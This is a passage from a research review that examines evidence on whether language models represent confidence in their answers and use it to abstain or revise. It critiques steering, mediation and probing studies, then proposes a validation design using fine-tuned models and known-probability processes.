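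A third possibility is that the signal prepares what the model will say or do about the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, the models chose whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models on two sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The median difference for calibrated answer probabilities was 0.018.

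As Kumaran acknowledges, this pattern would also appear if models simply withheld answers below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the models' choices but hardly predicted correctness. Activations at the newline, before any mention of withholding answers, also predicted Gemma's later choice, and steering could shift that choice. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer.

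But a model that firmly accepts a misconception will state high confidence, commit to the answer and be wrong. If answer probabilities don't fully capture that conviction, the part they miss will predict whether the model commits but not whether it is correct, as Kumaran found. Changing the stakes could help separate the two accounts. If the penalty for a mistake rises, a model should be less ready to commit, but its estimate of being right should stay the same.

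### Why stated confidence goes wrong

The confidence a model states is often far too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, that raise it. They took confidently stated wrong answers, replaced each with the true answer, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for stating a high number over a low one. They then traced which connections inside the model accounted for the drop.

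Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network eliminated 74–79% of its preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then pushed the ten most important components away from overconfidence. On one set of factual questions, this cut Llama's expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020. A gentler push left a larger calibration error (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). This suggests that the stronger push lowered the average rating to about the right level partly by making the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

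They also tested whether the circuit detects truth by replacing Qwen's wrong answers with other answers. A plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for high numbers almost as much as the true answer did (7.71 against 8.50 on their scale), and an unrelated phrase lowered it by 8.68. They conclude that the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true. But real confidence should produce the same pattern. A model that wrongly believes Henry Feilden was an architect should be less confident in "politician", the true answer, and in "priest" than in "architect". The test therefore shows that the circuit doesn't detect truth, but the circuit could still depend on what the model believes about the answer.

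The circuit for stated confidence shares few components with the one that retrieves the answer. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the stated confidence is disconnected from the model's knowledge. The DeepMind researchers take similar evidence as support for second-order confidence, in which a separate process evaluates the answer. Because a separate circuit fits both accounts, distinguishing them depends on whether it carries accurate information about the model's chance of being right.

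*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* argues that a model has accurate information about whether its answer is correct, but that this information doesn't reach the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Scores along such directions can still be correlated, so they also compared sets of several directions for each quantity. Even the best-matched combinations correlated at no more than 0.40, and removing all ten directions for accuracy left a probe for stated confidence with 96–99% of its explanatory power. These results are much better evidence than the angle alone that the two are largely separate.

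Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know when they are likely to be wrong and fail to say so. Their evidence is a probe that reads the activations before the model answers and is trained to predict how often the model answers each question correctly. The probe could be detecting how difficult the question is. They also steered each model to state the number that the probe predicted, which cut the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral 7B. As in the two-topic example, steering could reduce the error even if the model had no estimate of its own.

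Their steering vector may also represent a style of reporting. To get both high and low ratings for the same question, they added notes to the prompt, such as one telling the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. The vector is the average difference in activations between each question's high and low ratings, so much of it probably reflects whether the model was following an instruction to sound cautious.

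Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When they asked only for a rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63, though at a different layer. They suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates the model's confidence. But the prompt told the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The change must therefore come from the instructions.

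## Does a model act on its confidence?

A model could state low confidence in "Idaho" and give that answer anyway. The use claim requires that a low estimate change what the model does, for example by making it decline or try again. Most of the direct evidence concerns declining and comes from experiments that copy a method psychologists developed for animals, which can't report how sure they are.

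### Letting an animal decline a test

In 1995, researchers trained a dolphin to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle after low tones, but pressed it more and more often as the tone approached 2,100 hertz and the task became harder.

The dolphin meets the four criteria that Hampton sets in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) for calling such behaviour metacognition, meaning that the animal monitors and controls its own thinking. The main task must be scorable, accuracy on it must vary, the animal must have a second response, such as declining, and that response must correlate with accuracy.

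The dolphin may still have learned only that tones near 2,100 hertz seldom earn a reward. Hampton calls this a public mechanism, because it uses information anyone can observe. A bystander who heard the tone could predict the dolphin's success about as well as the dolphin could. A private mechanism would depend on a state that only the dolphin can access. Researchers use peer probes to apply the same reasoning to models.

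Hampton lists several simpler explanations and ways to exclude them:

- The animal may have learned which stimuli or delays go badly. If so, it should stop declining the right tests when researchers change them.
- It may be reacting to its own hesitation. Making it choose before the test appears removes that cue.
- Answering and declining may compete. If both are available at once and nothing pulls the animal strongly towards an answer, it is more likely to decline. Offering the choice before or after the test prevents this.

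In a later experiment, Hampton showed macaques a picture and tested their memory of it after a delay. On some trials they could skip the test for a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys skipped tests after long delays but stayed accurate on those they chose to take. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* adds that they were right more often on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. A monkey that reacted only to the delay would do equally well on chosen and forced tests after the same delay. But *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* points out that the monkeys might still have been reacting to the picture, skipping the test when it seemed hard to remember.

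Hampton (2019) sees solid grounds for believing that at least some primates have metacognition. *Knowing Ourselves Together* is more cautious, because simple reward learning may be enough to explain the animals' choices. As more direct evidence, it mentions that switching off part of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys can change how well their confidence tracks their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself.

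### The abstention study

Kumaran and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026). They cite studies suggesting that animals use confidence to decide whether to take a test or wait for a reward, including a 2008 paper by Kepecs and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, which they converted to multiple choice. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

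The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, calibrated on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked how confident it was.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.
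3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it faced the same choice.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

Both measures of confidence come from the first phase, before the model could abstain, so they can't simply reflect a decision to abstain. This phase plays the same role as the forced test in the macaque experiment. The last column of the table below is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

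| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Right among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

Abstaining raised accuracy, as it did for the macaques, but not by much. Gemma's two-point gain could be chance.

The researchers then tested whether answer probability in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve is

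$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(2.75 - 4.87\,C)$$

where $C$ is the calibrated probability of the option it chose when forced. GPT-4o would abstain on about 69% of questions where $C$ is 0.4 and on 24% where it is 0.8.

Answer probability was a stronger predictor than three rivals: question difficulty (measured by GPT-4o's success rate), how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and a set of ten numbers summarising the question's meaning. On a scale roughly comparable to the share of variation explained, answer probability alone scored 0.106, while none of the rivals exceeded 0.019. In a statistical model with all the predictors, the effect of answer probability was about ten times the size of any other.

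These comparisons make it unlikely that GPT-4o abstains just because a question is hard in general, but they are less thorough than they look. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the original summaries of meaning, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 questions, which all got a score of zero. For Gemma, difficulty still predicted abstention after the researchers accounted for answer probability. A score of 0.106 is also low, so something else must explain most of GPT-4o's decisions.

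The second phase can't rule out competition between responses, either. The model chooses between four answers and "abstain" in a single step. If the score for abstaining hardly varied between questions, the model would abstain whenever no answer had a high score, even if it never estimated its chance of being right.

### Steering towards answering

Phase 3 was meant to provide the causal evidence. The researchers gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the option to abstain, and kept the questions it answered correctly. They ranked these by margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They then averaged Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt, from which it produces its choice, and subtracted the average for 25 low-margin questions from the average for 25 high-margin questions.

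Adding this vector made Gemma abstain less often. Across layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from about 28% without steering to 7.0% with the strongest addition, and rose to 66.5% with the strongest subtraction. This large effect shows that the vector captures something that affects the decision to abstain.

To find out what that something is, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the routes by which it might occur. Their main mediator was the change in the margin:

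$$M = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Each unit of steering raised the margin by about 0.107, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product, 0.55, is 67% of steering's total effect of 0.82, and the researchers call this route "confidence redistribution". Another 26% went through a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence, which they call a policy shift. A direct effect of 0.32 remained, so the three parts add up to about 130% of the total. The researchers explain that the parts needn't sum to 100% in this kind of regression, but the mismatch makes 67% a loose figure.

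### Is the mediator the decision itself?

Gemma always gave the most probable response in these experiments, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer, making the margin negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowers a margin of 0.12 by 0.20, the margin becomes −0.08 and Gemma abstains. The starting margin and the mediator together therefore determine whether Gemma abstains.

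The mediation analysis therefore shows little beyond the fact that steering changes Gemma's choice by changing which option is most probable, as any vector that changed the choice would. Even a vector that encoded only "press 5" would appear to work by redistributing confidence.

The steering vector has a similar problem. In the low-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.29 and abstaining had 0.27, so Gemma had almost abstained. In the high-margin group, the figures were 0.64 and 0.12. The groups differ both in how probable the best answer was and in how close Gemma came to abstaining, and the vector mixes the two.

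The researchers built the vector from prompts with an abstain option because, they explain, a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used. That is a good way to get a strong vector, but it doesn't show that the vector represents confidence. In the supplement, they repeat the mediation analysis while controlling for question difficulty, and the share due to confidence redistribution is 71.0% or 70.5%, depending on whose difficulty scores they use. This control addresses the worry that steering might affect easy questions more than hard ones, but the circularity remains because the mediator is the same.

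The paper's analysis of Phase 4 strengthens the objection. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's answer probabilities with the abstain option present, these correlated at −0.91 with abstention, and the instructed threshold added little. They conclude that such probabilities are "post-decisional", meaning that they reflect a decision the model has already made. But the mediator in Phase 3 also uses probabilities measured with the abstain option present.

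A better mediator would be the top answer's share of the total probability Gemma gives to the four real answers, excluding the abstain option. If steering towards abstaining also lowered this share, it would probably be affecting something like confidence. The researchers rescaled the probabilities this way to compare the first two phases, but didn't use them as the mediator.

The accuracy figures are inconclusive. Gemma answered 33.5% of questions at the steering extreme that favoured abstaining and 93% at the other, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it answered the first set of questions in both conditions, it was right on about 51% of the additional questions. Steering that raised confidence should add less reliable answers, but the gap between 59% and 51% is small. However, Gemma's answer probability only modestly predicts correctness on these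 questions (AUROC 0.63), so even a decision based purely on confidence would not produce a large gap.

### Instructed thresholds

The threshold results avoid the circularity because they use answer probabilities from the first phase. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and at −0.69 with answer probability. The two had roughly additive effects, as we would expect if the model compares its confidence with the threshold.

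The models didn't follow the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. In the fitted curves, the switch came at about 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. Gemma also barely responded to the original wording of the instruction, so the researchers tried twenty paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

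Competition between responses could produce the same additive pattern. A higher threshold in the prompt might raise the score for abstaining, while a well-supported answer also has a high score. The model would then abstain more often when the threshold is higher and less often when the answer is more probable, without ever comparing a confidence estimate with the threshold. Still, the experiment shows that the models combine the instruction with something that tracks answer probability.

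### A second signal that predicts abstention

Stated confidence is harder to explain by competition, because the model gives it in a separate prompt after seeing its answer. In all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, difficulty and the other controls. Answer probability also predicted abstention after they accounted for stated confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, so each seems to carry some information about abstention that the other lacks.

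| Model | AUROC for correctness, answer probability | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | Fit to abstention, answer probability | Fit to abstention, stated confidence | Fit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

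The last three columns are for free abstention in the second phase and include the control predictors. Gemma's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was the better predictor of when Gemma would abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that second-order confidence helps determine whether the model answers. That would fit the use claim, since a model can act on a bad estimate. But it is doubtful that a signal that barely tracks correctness is an estimate of correctness. Stated confidence and abstention might instead both reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which the previous section discussed.

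Gemma's activations contain information about abstention that the two confidence measures do not capture. The researchers recorded the activations in the first phase, at the last token before the answer, and used them to predict whether Gemma would abstain in the second. After they removed what both confidence measures could explain, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. This fell only to 0.75 when they controlled for the full set of answer probabilities, and also when they controlled for difficulty, retrieval and meaning. A probe for correctness added nothing to the two confidence measures (AUROC 0.51).

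The paper leaves open what this extra information is. It could be a better estimate of confidence than either measure provides. It could also be a judgement that none of the options fits, since the second-phase prompt warned that this might happen. A model can be unsure which of two plausible options is right without thinking that both are wrong.

### The position before the answer

According to the abstention study, answer probability and stated confidence each capture only part of a richer representation at the last token before the answer. Probes on the activations at that token explained 58% of the variation in Gemma's answer probability and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other.

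The same group's *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that steering, patching and ablation at this position had no effect on the confidence Gemma later stated. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. By this position, the model in the abstention study has read four possible answers and can evaluate them, while the model in the verbal confidence study has read only an open-ended trivia question, with no answer yet to evaluate.

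The position also has a different function in each experiment. When Gemma decides whether to abstain, it produces the decision directly at this token. When it rates its confidence, it produces the rating at a colon much later in the prompt. Steering at that colon did change the rating, but we would expect this on almost any account, because the activations there produce the response. The same caution applies to the steering in the abstention study. Adding the abstention vector at the newline after an answer, and checking whether Gemma's stated confidence changed, would be more informative.

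### Revising a wrong answer

A model can also act on low confidence by changing its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, then judged each answer "Y" or "N" in response to a second prompt. In a third prompt, it received the question, its answer and its verdict, and had to say what it believed the correct answer was. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

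Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Because the third prompt repeated Gemma's verdict, the text of that verdict could explain this difference, regardless of any confidence represented in the activations beforehand. The result is therefore not clear evidence that confidence controls revision.

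The wrong answers that Gemma endorsed are a better test because they all have the same verdict, "Y", in the prompt. A probe at the newline after the answer predicted which of these answers Gemma would change anyway, with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for measures based on Gemma's outputs. The activations therefore contain information related to revision that isn't in the verdict. The researchers measured only how their interventions affected the verdicts, so we don't know whether this signal causes the revisions.

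According to the study, the newline also encodes whether Gemma can fix a mistake. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence did not predict which ones (0.524), and a combination of output measures did no better than chance (0.475). The probe reached 0.614. In Qwen2.5 7B, the output measures reached 0.575 and the probe 0.679.

Question difficulty may also explain this result, since second attempts could succeed more often on easier questions. The researchers tested this by adding a measure of difficulty, the share of twenty sampled answers that were correct, and the probe still improved the prediction. But the AUROC was already 0.915 before they added the probe, so the test probably covered all the questions, not just the 856 where Gemma changed its answer. In that case, most correct final answers were correct first answers that Gemma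 kept. Difficulty remains a plausible explanation for the changed answers.

The probe did better, from 0.813 to 0.859, when Gemma corrected wrong answers that the researchers had supplied. They suggest this is because Gemma changed more of those answers, which gave the probe more varied cases. However, Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly. Its ability to correct a supplied answer would depend largely on whether it knew the right one, so a probe that detected easy questions would predict its corrections well.

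### What a causal claim assumes

Many of these disputes are about how to interpret an intervention's effect, not whether it had one. To address this, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers on the internal workings of models state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims, meaning the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support those claims.

They set out five requirements. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, it should test the assumption, show how the result would change without it, or state what finding would count against it. It should also discuss what would happen to the conclusions if the assumptions failed.

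Lin and Liu argue that a successful intervention doesn't show why it succeeded. They cite research in which patching what seemed to be the direction for a known feature changed a model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction had the same effect. Patching assumes, among other things, that restoring an activation doesn't switch on another pathway, and researchers can't confirm this from the size of the effect.

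Their evidence that the problem is widespread is weaker. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on identification assumptions, but they chose the papers themselves and only one person coded them. A second audit found no such section in thirty papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

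Here is how the main results on using confidence look when we write out what they assume.

| Evidence | Proposed conclusion | Assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering changes how often Gemma abstains | Confidence drives abstention | The vector changes confidence, not just the preference for abstaining | Untested; the vector partly encodes that preference |
| The change in margin accounts for 67% of the effect | Steering works mainly through confidence | The margin is separate from the choice and comes before it | Fails; the sign of the margin is the choice |
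| First-phase confidence predicts later abstention | Models abstain because their confidence is low | Nothing else affects both confidence and abstention | Partial; controls for difficulty, retrieval and meaning |
| Patching the newline restores error detection | A stored evaluation helps to produce the verdict | The newline holds an evaluation, not a copy of the answer | Untested for verdicts; swaps between questions support it for stated confidence |

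In its mediation analysis, the abstention study explicitly assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence, which then changes abstention. The first assumption is safe because the researchers decided when to steer. The second is doubtful because Gemma's choice and the probabilities in the mediator come from the same output distribution. A mediation analysis also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome, but the paper doesn't list this assumption.

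Lin and Liu respond to the objection that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. This can be hard to do. The abstention study's assumption about the order of events sounds routine, but it is substantive because, for Gemma, a negative margin and a decision to abstain are the same thing.

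## What would an adequate validation study look like?

We can't check a confidence probe in an ordinary language model the way we check a thermometer in melting ice, because we know the temperature of the ice but nobody knows how confident the model is. Researchers have come closer with artificial processes whose correct probabilities they can calculate, and with models that they have taught some facts but not others.

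### Processes with known probabilities

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. Someone who starts watching at a random moment and sees a 1 can't tell whether it was the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so she should believe with probability 2/3 that the random digit comes next. If another 1 follows, that one must be the random digit, and she can be certain that 0 comes next.

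A machine that moves between hidden states as it prints is called a hidden Markov model. Let $\eta_i$ be the observer's probability that the machine is in state $i$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ the probability that from state $i$ it prints $x$ and moves to state $j$. After she sees $x$, her probability for state $j$ should be

$$\eta'_j = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_k \eta_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

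Because researchers can calculate this for every sequence, they can compare a probe's output with the right answer.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues introduced this test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the output of a three-state process. A linear regression on 64 activation values closely reproduced the exact probabilities of the three states, but it failed when they shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence. In another process, different beliefs about the hidden state often imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the activations matched the true distances well ($R^2$ = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31), so the regression was recovering more than the output distribution.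 Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer used these beliefs.

Later work found that a probe can mislead even when it predicts probabilities accurately. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a probe explained 92.5% of the variation in the exact probabilities of a four-state process, but a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did one given only the last four tokens. If the activations only preserve recent tokens, the probe can do much of the calculation itself.

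Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to Shai's network and steered it. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The least-squares probe had about 40 times less error, but steering along its direction hardly changed the network's predictions. Steering along the ridge direction changed them roughly as it should. The reason is visible in the weight that each probe gives to a direction $v$, once we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions:

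$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}(v, \text{target})}{\text{var}(v) + \lambda/n}$$

Least squares sets the penalty $\lambda$ to zero. Suppose one direction has variance 10 and covariance 2 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.2 and 10, so the probe's weight vector points almost entirely along the second direction, where the activations barely vary. With $\lambda/n$ = 0.1, the weights become 0.198 and 0.010.

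Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed Llama 2 7B for people's birth years. Testing on new data showed that the probe was bad in Llama, but didn't reveal the problem in the small network. A steering experiment may therefore fail because the probe found a poor direction, rather than because the model doesn't use the quantity. This may matter less for confidence, because the theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, for example, used strongly regularised logistic probes.

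The method also works in larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with another, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. The researchers acknowledge that this effect could come entirely from the part of the belief that fixes the next-token probabilities.

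One reason success here may not carry over to confidence is that accuracy can depend on staying close to the training conditions. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer's uncertainty differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average up to its training length, but by almost 400 times as much at 2.5 times that length.

We also can't infer what a network represents from how the data arose. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class affected predictions without interacting. But in 45% of runs, the nonlinear networks represented an interaction, according to a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

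Most importantly, a belief about a hidden state is different from confidence in an answer. A network must track the state to predict these sequences well, but a model can answer the rodeo question without estimating its chance of being right. These tests are therefore most useful for rejecting methods, because a probing method that fails when the correct result is known deserves little trust when the result is unknown.

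### Teaching some facts and withholding others

Teaching a model selected facts comes closer to the question, because the researcher knows which answers the model has had a chance to learn. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of invented facts, then asked in separate conversations whether it knew each answer. The study scored the replies by

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

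where $H$ is how often the model says yes about questions it gets right, $F$ is how often it says yes about those it gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. The model's score was 0.20, which would result from saying yes to 54% of the former and 46% of the latter. Further training on judging its knowledge of ordinary trivia raised the score to 0.65, equivalent to 63% and 37%. The model had never practised judging the invented facts, so it must have learned something general. It could still have been recognising names and phrases from the facts it was taught.

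Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, took versions of one model saved at different points in training and collected questions that one version answered correctly and another didn't. Question difficulty can't explain why only one version was correct, because both versions get the same question. When they copied an early version's confidence scores onto later versions, the scores had AUROCs above 0.8 on the full trivia set, but exactly 0.5 on the questions where the versions differed.

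Wang and colleagues also trained a confidence estimator on two versions of a model at once, with real labels for one and random labels for the other. It worked on the first version, with no loss in performance, and usually failed on the second. Evidently, many different signals can produce the same AUROC in one version.

Uncertainty that researchers induce may resemble natural uncertainty. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, made models worse at easy questions, either by training them to forget or by adding random noise. When tested on the original models with hard questions, probes trained on the weakened models were better calibrated than probes trained on the original models. This is encouraging, but the ordinary probes had few errors to learn from, since the original models got over 90% of the easy questions right.

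### A study that researchers could run

The following design combines these ideas. It uses Olmo 3 7B, because its developers publish its training text, so researchers can count how often a name occurs. They would fine-tune ten copies and use three sets of questions:

- **Invented people.** There are 3,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and a university, and each fact has eight possible answers. Every copy independently learns each birthplace with probability 0.8, each employer with probability 0.5 and each university with probability 0.2. Filler sentences make every name equally common for every copy.
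- **Altered facts.** These are 2,000 real facts that the model already knew. For half of them, ten training passages all give the same false answer. For the other half, seven passages give the false answer and three give the true one.
- **Trivia.** These are 5,000 ordinary questions, which ten unrelated models also answer.

A model can be confident about a fact it hasn't learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes hallucination as overconfidence about facts missing from training, and checks for it by comparing the model's loss with a baseline, the loss from guessing with no knowledge. With eight equally likely answers, the baseline is ln 8, or 2.08. If a copy's loss on untaught facts is well above that, it is guessing confidently, and the researchers should not treat those facts as low-confidence cases.

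In this study's multitrait-multimethod matrix, six of the sixteen pairings are impossible, and two others only duplicate the measures of confidence.

| | Probe | Report | Sampling | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Trained on whether the model's answers are right | "How likely is your answer to be right?" | Share of 20 samples that match the answer | Withdraws the answer at a given penalty |
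| Difficulty | Trained on the share of other models that are right | "How many other models would get this right?" | Impossible | Impossible |
| Familiarity | Trained on how often the name occurs in the training text | "How well known is this name?" | Impossible | Impossible |
| Correctness | Same labels as the confidence probe | Same question as for confidence | Impossible | Impossible |

Sampling and abstention concern the model's own answer, so they can't measure how well other models answer or how common a name is. Correctness has no separate measure inside the model, because a probe trained on correctness is the same as the confidence probe, and asking the model whether its answer is correct is the same as asking for its confidence. A grader therefore has to judge correctness, and only cases where confidence and correctness conflict can separate the two.

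To correct the trivia correlations for noise, the researchers take each measurement twice. They train each probe once on each half of the training questions, ask for each report in two fresh conversations, and split the twenty samples into two sets of ten. If the confidence probe agrees with stated confidence and sampling agreement when easy and hard questions are pooled, but not among questions of similar difficulty, it is probably measuring difficulty. The probe also fails if its corrected correlation with the familiarity probe is higher than its corrected correlations with the other measures of confidence.

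For each copy, the researchers train one probe on its own activations and a peer probe on another copy's, both to predict whether the first copy answers correctly about the invented people. They score the probes separately for birthplaces, employers and universities. Because each copy learned its facts independently, within a category one copy's success on a question doesn't help predict another's. The researchers therefore don't need to select questions on which the copies disagree, a step that penalized peer probes in Ashuach and colleagues' study. If a copy's own probe does no better than the peer probe, that is strong evidence against the claim that its score reflects the copy's own chance of being right. Doing better would be weaker evidence for the claim, since the advantage could come from traces of a retrieved fact without any estimate of success.

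**Conflict cases.** The researchers compare two groups of answers. The first contains false answers, drawn from the altered facts, that all ten passages supported and that the copy gives in at least 18 of 20 samples. The second contains true answers that only three passages supported and that the copy gives in at most 8 of 20. The AUROC is the chance that a measure scores an answer from the first group above one from the second. It should be well above 0.5 for a measure of confidence, below 0.5 for a measure of truth, and about 0.5 for a measure of exposure to the passages.

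Using altered facts in both groups matters because fine-tuning can leave traces. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied false facts implanted in models. It included implanted true facts when training some of its probes, so that the probes couldn't identify the false ones just by detecting synthetic training text.

The study needs enough of these cases. Hanley and McNeil published a standard formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUROC $A$ from $n_1$ cases of one kind and $n_2$ of the other:

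$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_2-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_2}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUROC of 0.60 with 100 cases of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.429 and $Q_2$ is 0.45, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 + 99 \times 0.0686 + 99 \times 0.09}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.04$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.68, which barely excludes chance. An AUROC of 0.55 would be distinguishable from chance with 400 cases of each kind, where the standard error is 0.02, but not with 100. Comparing two probes requires more cases. If the probes' errors were unrelated, a lead of 0.03, about what Ashuach and colleagues found, would only just reach significance with 1,400 cases of each kind. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so researchers who pool the ten copies should resample whole facts, keeping all the copies' answers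 to each fact together.

To test transfer, the researchers apply the probe trained on questions about invented people to trivia, reworded questions and arithmetic, without refitting it. They then compare the probe's scores across these tasks for answers with the same sampling agreement. If answers that a copy of the model gives in 14 of 20 samples have an average score of 0.7 on trivia and 0.4 on arithmetic, the score doesn't mean the same thing in both.

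Correctness alone is a poor guide to whether transfer has succeeded. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict how accurately they would answer. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training questions, but on more distant ones they followed how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were. On unfamiliar medical topics, for instance, one model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues present this as a limitation, and it is one for catching errors. It is more encouraging for measuring confidence, since confidence should be high when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer.

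### Changing confidence and nothing else

The intervention uses the direction from the invented-people probe. The researchers fit this probe without any prompts that offer the chance to abstain, so its direction can't simply encode a preference for abstaining. They choose the ridge penalty and steering strength on one set of questions and test on another, because a probe chosen for its steering effect will show that effect on the questions used to choose it.

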